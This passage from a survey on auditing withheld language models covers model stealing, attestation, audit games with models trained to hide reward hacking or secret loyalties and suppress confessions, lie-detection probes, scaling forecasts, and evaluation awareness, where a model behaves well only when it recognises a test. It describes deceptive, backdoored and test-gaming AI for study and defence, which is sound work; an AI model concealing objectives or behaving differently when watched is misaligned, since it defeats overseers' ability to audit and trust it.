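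Companies regard such details as trade secrets, and a competitor could learn them the same way an auditor could. After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the method, both companies changed their interfaces to make it harder or more expensive to use. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted a setting for making chosen tokens more or less likely. In March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes distorting the scores so that their rank no longer reveals the model's width. A large enough distortion could also hide the small shifts that show an auditor that a model has changed.

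An auditor can track changes to a model using only the probabilities of a few leading tokens, but needs a great many scores from a great many prompts to find the model's width. A developer could reasonably provide those few probabilities and refuse the larger set of scores, or give approved auditors more than it gives the public.

Special hardware could prove a model's identity without revealing any scores. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed environment and issue a signed record of the software and weights they have loaded. If an evaluator recorded a fingerprint of the weights during an assessment, customers could later check that the interface was using the same ones. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, the number of tokens processed per second fell by less than 3%. Purely mathematical proofs are much slower. One system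 takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion weights, according to *From Models to Services*. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation, and the hardware approach also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. If the system prompt or safety filters run outside the sealed environment, the provider can still change them without altering the record.

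## Finding a planted flaw with more and with less access

Even when an interface serves the right model, an auditor still has to find its flaws. Researchers can't easily measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws to check an audit against. They therefore plant a flaw by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then give auditors different kinds of access to the model and see which of them find the flaw.

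### Four teams and one hidden aim

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this aim. Reward hacking means exploiting faults in the grader to get high marks instead of doing what the user wants. Four teams then looked for the aim without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface failed.

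One failure is weak evidence for a general rule. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the interface team. The result is also weak evidence of how often interface-only teams fail. At the usual 5% threshold, it rules out only success rates above 95%, because a team that succeeds with probability q fails with probability 1 − q.

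The comparison also changes access to the weights and access to the training data at the same time. A team with the training data can search it for signs of what the model learned without looking at the weights, so it is unclear whether the successful auditors needed white-box access or whether the data alone would have been enough.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. This supports the same conclusion, but such games are hard to run in large numbers because skilled auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the game repeatable by having AI agents audit the model that Marks and colleagues had built.

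### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter every user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others misbehave only in narrow circumstances. For example, some give nothing but positive feedback when the user is a researcher from Anthropic.

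All 56 models started as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had displayed it. They adapted the second method from Marks and colleagues. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used two kinds of training to stop them. In one, the model imitated its own answers with the confessions edited out. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions, and it produced models that revealed less. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of suppressing confessions gave four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

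The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations and ran each one 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

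The main black-box tools change the text around the conversation. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues raw text that has no chat format. The white-box tools read or change the target's activations. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to them to push the target towards honesty or confession. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features that people can interpret, such as one for criticism of government.

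| Tool in addition to chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

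The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and gives the agent all of the target's answers.

The five white-box tools helped most on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had not gone through KTO, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the KTO models. The best black-box tools beat them even on the easiest models.

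White-box tools helped in some cases. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a user brought up a specific law. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools that used a helper. No white-box tool helped with the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another. In user sampling, the target had to write the user's messages. It invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed that clue.

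### Why the deeper tools did worse

These results count against the view that deeper access always gives better results. But an auditor with the weights can also run every black-box tool, so the extra access is not a disadvantage. AuditBench compares particular tools used by a particular agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to reach the correct answer even when it had good evidence.

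In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. At other times the agent had a real clue but didn't see what it meant. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

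A more capable agent might do better with the same readings, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their results are weak evidence of what a human expert could learn from the activations.

The successful black-box tools also require more access than most outsiders have. The agent with chat alone had roughly the same access as a person using a chat window, while the three tools in the table need control over the raw text the model receives. A developer could grant that control without sharing any weights. In AuditBench, it improved results by up to 22.5 percentage points, provided a helper supplied the prompts.

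No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and then been trained with KTO. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 points. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that five black-box techniques never detected a narrow planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured.

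### Training the model to see what it learns easily

An auditor can also learn about a model by trying to change it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model with a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it openly. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a share p of the adjustable weights change. If p is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. In between, a model that already had the behaviour should be ahead. They measure this with the ratio

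R = (behaviour score after training a share p) / (behaviour score after training all the adjustable weights).

One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Nobody had planted this flaw; other researchers had found it with a large automated search for prompts. The same search had found no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adjustable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours, so the method can work on a natural flaw.

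Kane and colleagues also trained five models with hidden behaviours, and a control for each. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models from their controls, but limited fine-tuning separated all five pairs. It also separated seven smaller AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, although the researchers had picked models that already showed their behaviour clearly.

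The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but must suspect the right behaviour and have a comparison model or comparison behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method could be useful for withheld models because some companies already offer fine-tuning through an interface. They could adapt this service to restrict which weights change, without ever showing the auditor the weights.

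### Varying access, queries and computing capacity together

Goyal and two colleagues ask how far an auditor can make up for missing access with other resources. One of those colleagues, Cen, had earlier argued in joint work with Alur that auditors need at least black-box access. The question arises in practice, as in the 2026 Hugging Face investigation, where outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

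The auditor in their experiments is a small neural network called a probe. It takes in whatever information the auditor has about the target model and returns a verdict. Goyal and colleagues varied how far into the target the probe could see, how many queries it had to learn from, and how many weights the probe itself had, which is their measure of computing capacity. Access starts with the target's answer, then adds its scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers one by one, beginning with the one nearest the output. (Hidden layers are the stages of the calculation between input and output.)

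| | Fairness | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Does the reported answer belong to the question asked? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Queries available to the auditor | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 transcripts for each language model |
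| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,186 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUC | AUC |

They trained probes for every combination of the three resources, 64 times each with different random choices.

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

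With probes of at least 10,000 weights, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the hidden layers by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is the small sample. If an auditor simply compares the share of positive predictions in n/2 queries from each group, the standard error of the difference is at most

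√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n,

which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. The result supports Cen and Alur's doubts that auditors of New York's hiring tools need more than black-box access.

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. For example, when an auditor asks about an applicant whom a bank's model refuses, the bank might return the decision on a similar applicant whom the model accepts. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains the most information about which input the model received. More queries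 helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final answer.

Even full access brought the average to only about 0.69, though this includes auditors with a single query per model. The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. Goyal and colleagues had the developer substitute a query on which the model was about as confident as on the real one. In a variant where the developer ignored confidence, auditors could detect nearly every substitution from the raw score alone.

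### Detecting lies in large language models

The third task used conversations from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When Llama was instructed to deceive and asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, it replied that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers that question correctly. The probe sees the question and the reply but not the instruction.

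Averaged over the four models, the largest probes achieved these AUCs:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Word probabilities as well | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| One hidden layer as well | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Two hidden layers | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Five hidden layers | 0.942 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

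Access to the first hidden layer brought by far the largest gain, and access to deeper layers added little. More transcripts helped most when the probe had no access to hidden layers.

Goyal and colleagues use level curves to describe how one resource can replace another. A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that give the same result, as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height. An auditor can get the same result with less of one resource and more of another where the curve slopes, but more of a resource changes nothing where the curve runs parallel to that resource's axis.

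An AUC of 0.981 appears three times in the table:

- one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts
- two hidden layers and 1,800 transcripts
- five hidden layers and 560 transcripts

An auditor with five layers therefore needs 2,440 fewer transcripts (81%) than an auditor with one. A developer that refuses to show five layers could instead offer one layer and more transcripts. However, the number of transcripts that the extra layers replace differs between models. On Llama, one layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.984, while five layers and 560 transcripts gave 0.979. An auditor with five layers would have needed more than 1,000 transcripts to match 0.984.

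Transcripts also take more work than ordinary queries, because the probe learns from examples already labelled as honest or dishonest. Liars' Bench labelled its examples by instructing the models to lie and testing their knowledge. An auditor of a withheld model would need to do the same.

Without any hidden layers, even 3,000 transcripts gave a lower average than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues conclude that, on average, more data does not replace access. But the average conceals large differences between the models:

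| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 |

On Mistral, the additional transcripts more than made up for the missing layer, and on Gemma they almost exactly made up for it. Qwen accounts for most of the difference in the averages. A regulator who based access requirements on tests of Qwen would demand more access than auditors need for Mistral. More varied data might have worked better, since the largest samples added more conversations about the same few hundred statements.

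Computing capacity mattered least. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035, and a simple logistic regression did about as well as the best probes. But these results cover only the size of the classifier. The successful tools in AuditBench used their extra computation on a helper that wrote prompts, which brought the largest gains. An auditor with more computing power would probably do better to use it on such a helper than on a larger classifier.

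All these scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve, because another method might make better use of the same resources. This matters most for the black-box results, where the probe receives the reply only as a compressed count of its word pieces and can't look anything up. Anyone with an atlas could tell from the text alone that Llama was lying about Bishkek. A fact-checking program with no access to hidden layers would probably beat 0.863 on such statements, so the experiment may overstate how much access helps when the auditor can check the facts. Fact-checking doesn't help when a model lies about its own intentions or abilities.

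### Lies the detector had not seen

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In the "convincing game", a model describes its own character falsely. In the other two settings, a user announces a harmful purpose and asks about dangerous knowledge, and the model lies by claiming not to know the answer or by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong.

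With 3,000 transcripts and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the new ones. The results varied widely between models:

| New kind of lie | Model | Reply text only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| False self-description | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| False self-description | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Denying knowledge | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
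| Denying knowledge | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Choosing a wrong answer | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Choosing a wrong answer | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Choosing a wrong answer | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |

For wrong answers, more access sometimes made the probe worse. On Llama, it scored 0.570 with the word probabilities but only 0.492 with access to the hidden layers. As the training set grew from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, the full-access average fell from 0.695 to 0.668 on new lies but kept rising on familiar ones. Larger probes helped slightly.

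One likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The probes were not given the instruction, but the model had it in its context while producing the reply, so the hidden layers may contain information about it. That would also explain why, on Llama, the drop was smallest for false self-descriptions, since those conversations can also include an instruction to lie. Some of the apparent value of the first hidden layer may therefore come from the researchers' instructions to lie, which would be absent when a model deceives for its own reasons.

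### Planted flaws and natural ones

Two of the three tasks of Goyal and colleagues used extremely small targets. Each classifier takes in five numbers and passes them through layers of 32, 16 and 8 units to a single output, which makes

(5 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 8 + 8) + (8 + 1) = 865 weights.

The largest fairness probe had about 200,000 weights, more than 200 times as many as the model it was auditing, whereas an auditor of a leading language model would have a probe much smaller than the model. Outputs should still be enough to measure an average gap, because that finding follows from how the gap is defined. There is much less reason to expect the figures for substituted answers to hold for large models. Goyal and colleagues also needed full access to their targets to draw the curves, so nobody outside the developer can do the same for a withheld model. Outsiders have to use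 a curve from an open model instead, and the differences between Mistral and Qwen show how misleading that could be.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations, while a flaw that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their agent could also assume that a flaw existed, and it had ten guesses. A real auditor has to decide whether a model has a hidden flaw, and listing ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, could discredit an audit report. AuditBench does not measure how often its agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

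But planted flaws can also be harder to find, because the researchers trained their models not to confess. Qwen had no such training to hide its false claims about running code, and a large enough search for prompts brought them out.

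## Predicting a large model's behaviour from smaller ones

The Qwen model that falsely claimed to have run code was open, so researchers could search it for the flaw directly. An outsider can't do that with a larger, withheld model from the same family, but can measure the behaviour in several smaller models and extrapolate to the withheld model's size. Developers often do this to plan expensive training runs. An auditor can learn more from several sizes than from the single small version of GPT-2 that was public in February 2019, because comparing sizes shows whether a behaviour changes with size and how fast.

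### Fitting a line and reading off the next size

The usual starting point is a power law:

E(N) = A · N⁻ᵅ

Here N is the number of weights in billions, E(N) is the error rate, A is the error rate of a model with 1 billion weights, and α sets how quickly the error falls as models grow. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

ln E(N) = ln A − α · ln N.

The auditor measures several models, plots the logarithms, finds the line that runs closest to the points and extends it to the next size.

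Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must carry out one step of a programming task. The 1-billion-weight model gets the step wrong 40% of the time, the 4-billion model 20% and the 16-billion model 10%. The error halves whenever the size quadruples, so α is 0.5 and A is 0.40. For a model with 64 billion weights, the auditor predicts

0.40 / √64 = 0.05,

or 5%. The auditor should write this down before testing the larger model. If the measured error is 5.5%, the trend has held for one more size. If it is 12%, something changed between 16 and 64 billion. Small measurement errors also matter. Had the 16-billion model scored 12% instead of 10%, the best line would have predicted about 6.4%.

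The method assumes that the trend continues, and there are four reasons why it may not:

- The behaviour needs an ability that the small models lack.
- The developer trains different sizes differently after pre-training.
- The trend changes direction at some size.
- The larger model recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

An ability can seem to be missing from small models only because the test is too strict. Suppose the programming task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model succeeds at each step with probability p and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p²⁰. The same invented models then give these results:

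| Weights | Success at one step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 60% | 0.004% |
| 4 billion | 80% | 1.2% |
| 16 billion | 90% | 12% |
| 64 billion | 95% | 36% |

As the model grows from 4 to 64 billion weights, its success rate on a single step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, while its success rate on the whole task rises from about 1% to about 36%. An auditor who gave the 4-billion-weight model 50 complete tasks would have a 56% chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the family can't do the task. Scoring single steps instead would show steady progress, from which the auditor could have predicted the 36%.

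The formula is reliable only if the steps are independent. A model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than p²⁰, and small models may not show this skill. Some jumps in performance are also real, for instance when one step requires knowledge that the small models don't have at all.

### Forecasting test scores

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a well-known forecast of this kind. The company predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the trend to the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI had access to its own model and training runs, which outsiders lacked.

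Programming was probably a favourable case for such forecasts. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published data and found that test scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely.

Scores on reasoning tests are especially hard to predict from small models. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same data. The larger ones improved steadily on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but the 1-billion-weight model's scores were very noisy and trended downwards, which would have wrongly suggested that more training made models worse at mathematics. Developers therefore often use proxies of up to 15 billion weights for reasoning, even though a single training run of a 7-billion-weight model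 can cost more than $50,000.

Koh and colleagues got more out of the small model by scoring it differently. A leading model first solves each problem and writes out its reasoning. The researchers then check how much probability the small model gives to each piece of that text, so the small model doesn't have to solve anything. Some pieces matter more than others: a line break says nothing about mathematical ability, while a step such as "sum modulo 9" does. They therefore weight each piece by the leading model's own confidence in it:

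score = −ln(small model's probability) × weight,

where the weight runs from 0 to 1 and a lower score is better. If the small model gives a piece a probability of 0.25, that piece adds 1.25 to the score at a weight of 0.9, but only 0.14 at a weight of 0.1.

With this score, the 1-billion-weight model was useful for predicting how models with 13 and 32 billion weights would perform on six tests of mathematics, science, coding and common sense. On average, the fitted curves explained 83% to 87% of the variation in the larger models' results, and their predictions were off by 1.3 to 1.5 points. The small model was a better predictor with the new score than proxies 7 to 13 times its size were with ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, researchers used models with fewer than 100 million weights to rank 25 training datasets by how well a 1.2-billion-weight model would perform after training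 on them. The ranking put 80.8% of the pairs in the right order.

These results are encouraging for developers, but an outsider could not easily reproduce them for a withheld model. Koh and colleagues needed the larger model's test scores as well as the smaller one's to fit their curves. They had 15 checkpoints of each model, fitted the curve to 12 of them at a time and predicted the other three. An outsider without scores from the withheld model can measure the small model but cannot fit the curve.

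### Predicting how well a safety probe will work

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives the most thorough forecasts of a safety-related quantity. A safety probe checks a model's activations for signs of trouble, such as a harmful request. Anthropic, where Wei works, monitors its models with such probes. Each new model needs a new probe, so the developer would like to know in advance how well it will work.

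Wu and Wei built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a probe can't succeed just by spotting suspicious vocabulary. In one pair, one sentence gives the branch of the military in which a man served, and the other names a different branch. In a pair about harmful requests, one user asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the other asks about stage money.

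They trained probes on 20 base models (models that have only been through pre-training) from five families. They defined the error as 1 − AUC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On true and false statements, the error fell from 0.18 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion. The fitted law is

E(N) = 0.15 · N⁻⁰·²²,

which means that each doubling of the size lowers the error by about 14%. This is the error with a million labels. With fewer labels, D, the error is higher:

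E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D · √N), with B = 3,400.

For a model with 16 billion weights, the lowest error the probe can reach is about 0.08. With 850 labels, the probe has covered half the distance from guessing to that best result, and its error is 0.29. With 8,500 labels, it has covered 10/11 of the distance, and its error is 0.12. Larger models need fewer labels because √N is larger.

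Wu and Wei then fitted the law to the smallest models of a family, at least three of them, and predicted the next size. They did this 72 times, and in 72% of cases the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, which is roughly what someone might draw by eye, was that close in only 54%. Predictions with fewer labels or further ahead did less well:

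| What they predicted | Number of predictions | Within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Next size, with the most labels | 72 | 72% |
| Next size, with any number of labels | 702 | 47% |
| 32 and 72 billion from models up to 7 billion, probe reading every layer | 120 | 46% |
| The same, probe reading one layer | 94 | 40% |

A miss of 0.02 is 10% of an error of 0.2 but 40% of an error of 0.05, and 53 of the 72 measured errors were at most 0.1. Models of neighbouring sizes also have fairly similar errors, so even a simple forecast can look good. Wu and Wei checked this by predicting that the next model would have the same error as the last one. That guess came within 25% of the measured error in 49% of cases, and the law did so in 72%. The law improves on the guess, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

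They also made a more demanding prediction from Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion weights. They calculated that, on the 32-billion-weight model, a simple probe would work better with fewer than 9,300 labels and a more complex one would work better with more. The measured crossover was at 9,100 labels.

The estimate of α depends heavily on how many model sizes are fitted. When Wu and Wei fitted only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and a negative α would mean that larger models are harder to read. With four sizes, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.25. Many developers publish only two or three sizes of a model, which is too few for a reliable slope.

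These laws predict how easily a probe can read something in a model's activations, not how often the model lies or helps with a harmful request. A model could fulfil every harmful request even if a probe detects those requests almost perfectly.

### Training after the base stage

A withheld model is usually a finished assistant, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant can shift the trend. Wu and Wei tested this with the Qwen2.5 assistants, which come in the same seven sizes as the base models. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the assistants' probe error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. When they fitted the law to the smaller assistants instead, the prediction for the next larger assistant was within 0.02 in all four cases with the most labels. An auditor should therefore compare models at the same stage of training.

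That isn't always possible, because developers may use different final training for different sizes of model. OLMo-3, an open family, includes an "Instruct" model with 7 billion weights and a "Think" model with 32 billion. If those two models differ in how often they refuse requests, an outsider can't tell whether size or training is the cause. The problem is worse for a withheld model, since the developer may give its flagship more safety training than the small models it releases, or train it on different tasks. The mismatch can make the flagship safer or less safe than the small models suggest.

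### When larger models behave worse

Inverse scaling occurs when a measured quality gets worse as models get larger. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reports an example in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The benchmark generates new test prompts, partly from records of real AI incidents, so that models can't have memorised them. Another language model judges whether each answer to a harmful request is safe. The benchmark also tests whether models answer factual questions correctly and whether they withhold private details contained in a document.

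| Gemma 3 | Unsafe answers | Factual questions without a wrong answer | Private details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.2% | 46.4% | 29.8% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% | 74.2% | 23.9% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 82.7% | 37.5% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% | 85.6% | 25.4% |

The larger models were much better at facts but gave more unsafe answers, and privacy showed no clear trend. Greater size can therefore improve some behaviours and worsen others within one family, so a good forecast for one behaviour is little help in predicting the others.

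Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers and noticed that the larger model often gave a disclaimer and then complied. When asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down, the 27-billion-parameter model gave a strong warning, then step-by-step instructions, including scripts for the conversation. The 1-billion-parameter model refused. In another example, a user wanted to write about an eating disorder without moderators removing the posts. The larger model explained how to get past automated filters, while the smaller one gave only general advice on phrasing. The smaller model may have been more cautious, but it may also have known too little about filters to say anything harmful.

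An outsider who fitted the best power law to the first three Gemma models' results (6.2%, 8.6% and 15.6%) would have predicted about 19.6% for the 27-billion-parameter model, five points too high. A curve through only the two smallest models predicts 13.5%, which is closer only by luck, since the same curve gives 11.1% for the 12-billion model instead of 15.6%. The benchmark has 1,768 harmful prompts, so chance could easily explain the slight improvement from 12 to 27 billion parameters, but not the difference between 1 and 27 billion.

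There is some doubt about the 27-billion model's safety rate. In most of the paper's results, the main judge rated 85.5% of its answers safe, but in a comparison of two judges, the same judge rated only 13.5% safe. Either rate makes it less safe than the 1-billion model, but the two lead to very different forecasts for a larger model.

The choice of test can also hide a trend. On an older leaderboard with fixed prompts, the safety scores of the four Gemma models were all between 92.2% and 93.3%. Scores on that leaderboard were already near the maximum, and it averages refusal tests with tests for harmful language in a model's text. Across 24 models, Deniz and colleagues found that results on the refusal tests agreed fairly well with results on their new prompts, but the leaderboard's overall safety ranking showed no agreement with them.

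Other families behaved differently from Gemma 3. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 0.9% and 1.4% as size increased from 4 to 122 billion weights. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion model gave more unsafe answers than the 8-billion one, but the pattern did not extend to the smaller sizes. An auditor who had studied only Gemma 3 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that larger models are generally less safe.

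The direction can also change from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, using 350 prompts that pressed the model to agree with a false claim, approve of bad behaviour or flatter the user. A judge rated each answer from 1 (appropriate) to 5 (sycophantic).

| Generation | Flash, the smaller model | Pro, the larger model |
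|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.53 | 1.46 |

In generation 2.5 the larger model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but in generation 3.0 it was slightly less so. Someone who had learned from the 2.5 pair that size increases sycophancy would have predicted the wrong order for the 3.0 pair.

The difference in generation 3.0 is only 0.07 points, and the measurements are too imprecise for it to be strong evidence. The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the audited models. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, gave scores 0.34 points lower on average. Five people also checked some of the ratings, but one was Keough himself and three were members of his family. The averages include answers given under instructions to correct the user's mistakes, and these instructions affected scores much more than model size did. One short instruction lowered the average score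 across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16. An auditor who didn't know a withheld model's system prompt could misjudge its sycophancy by far more than the difference between Flash and Pro.

### When a larger model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a trend in test results point the wrong way. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers in a share r of real uses, that it recognises a share a of the test questions, and that it always behaves well when it does. The test then shows a rate of

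(1 − a) · r.

Three hypothetical models all have r = 10%. If the smallest recognises no test questions, the next recognises 40% of them and the largest 80%, their measured rates are 10%, 6% and 2%. The auditor would see rapid improvement and predict that the next larger model would be even safer, although the models' behaviour in real use had not changed.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models distinguish tests from real use more clearly, following a power law. The researchers studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. For every layer of each model, they computed the average difference between its activations on test-like prompts and on ordinary ones. They then checked how well this difference separated the two kinds of prompt in a different dataset of 400 entries.

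The measure has two weaknesses. The researchers kept only the best layer of each model, and larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a good result by luck. They also plotted the AUC's distance from 0.5 in either direction, which counts a probe that consistently confuses tests with real use as a success. If the 400 prompts are evenly divided and the layers are unrelated, luck alone would typically put the best of 24 layers about 0.06 from 0.5, and the best of 80 about 0.08. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true effect is smaller. It can't explain a large trend, but it would exaggerate a weak one.

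The selection of models is a bigger problem. The researchers left out the Qwen models, whose results did not rise with size, and suggested that these models had seen test material in training. That may be true, but the Qwen results are also a reason to doubt that the law holds for every family. The largest Gemma model was an outlier too. Apart from the Qwen models, the study names only ten models: five from the Gemma family, two each from Llama and Phi-3, and one from GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS result depended heavily on the template that wraps the prompt, even with the same weights.

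The trend could also arise because larger models represent most differences between texts more clearly. Wu and Wei found that probes read all six of the properties they studied, including whether a statement is true, more easily in larger models. One of the test-like prompts asks the model whether it knows it is being evaluated and offers two answers to choose from, while an ordinary prompt asks for a lecture on project management. A probe could separate the two by their format. Even a model that does represent "this is a test" may not act on it. The claim that this law allows researchers to forecast deceptive behaviour in future models therefore goes well beyond the evidence. To support it, researchers would have to show that larger models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

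### Between sizes, generations and developers

Interpolation means estimating a model's behaviour from measurements of both smaller and larger models. It is usually more reliable than extrapolating beyond the largest measured model, but it can still fail. A power law through the 4- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models predicts that 11.6% of the 12-billion-parameter model's answers will be unsafe, but the measured figure was 15.6%. Outsiders can rarely interpolate, because a withheld model is usually larger or newer than everything its developer has released.

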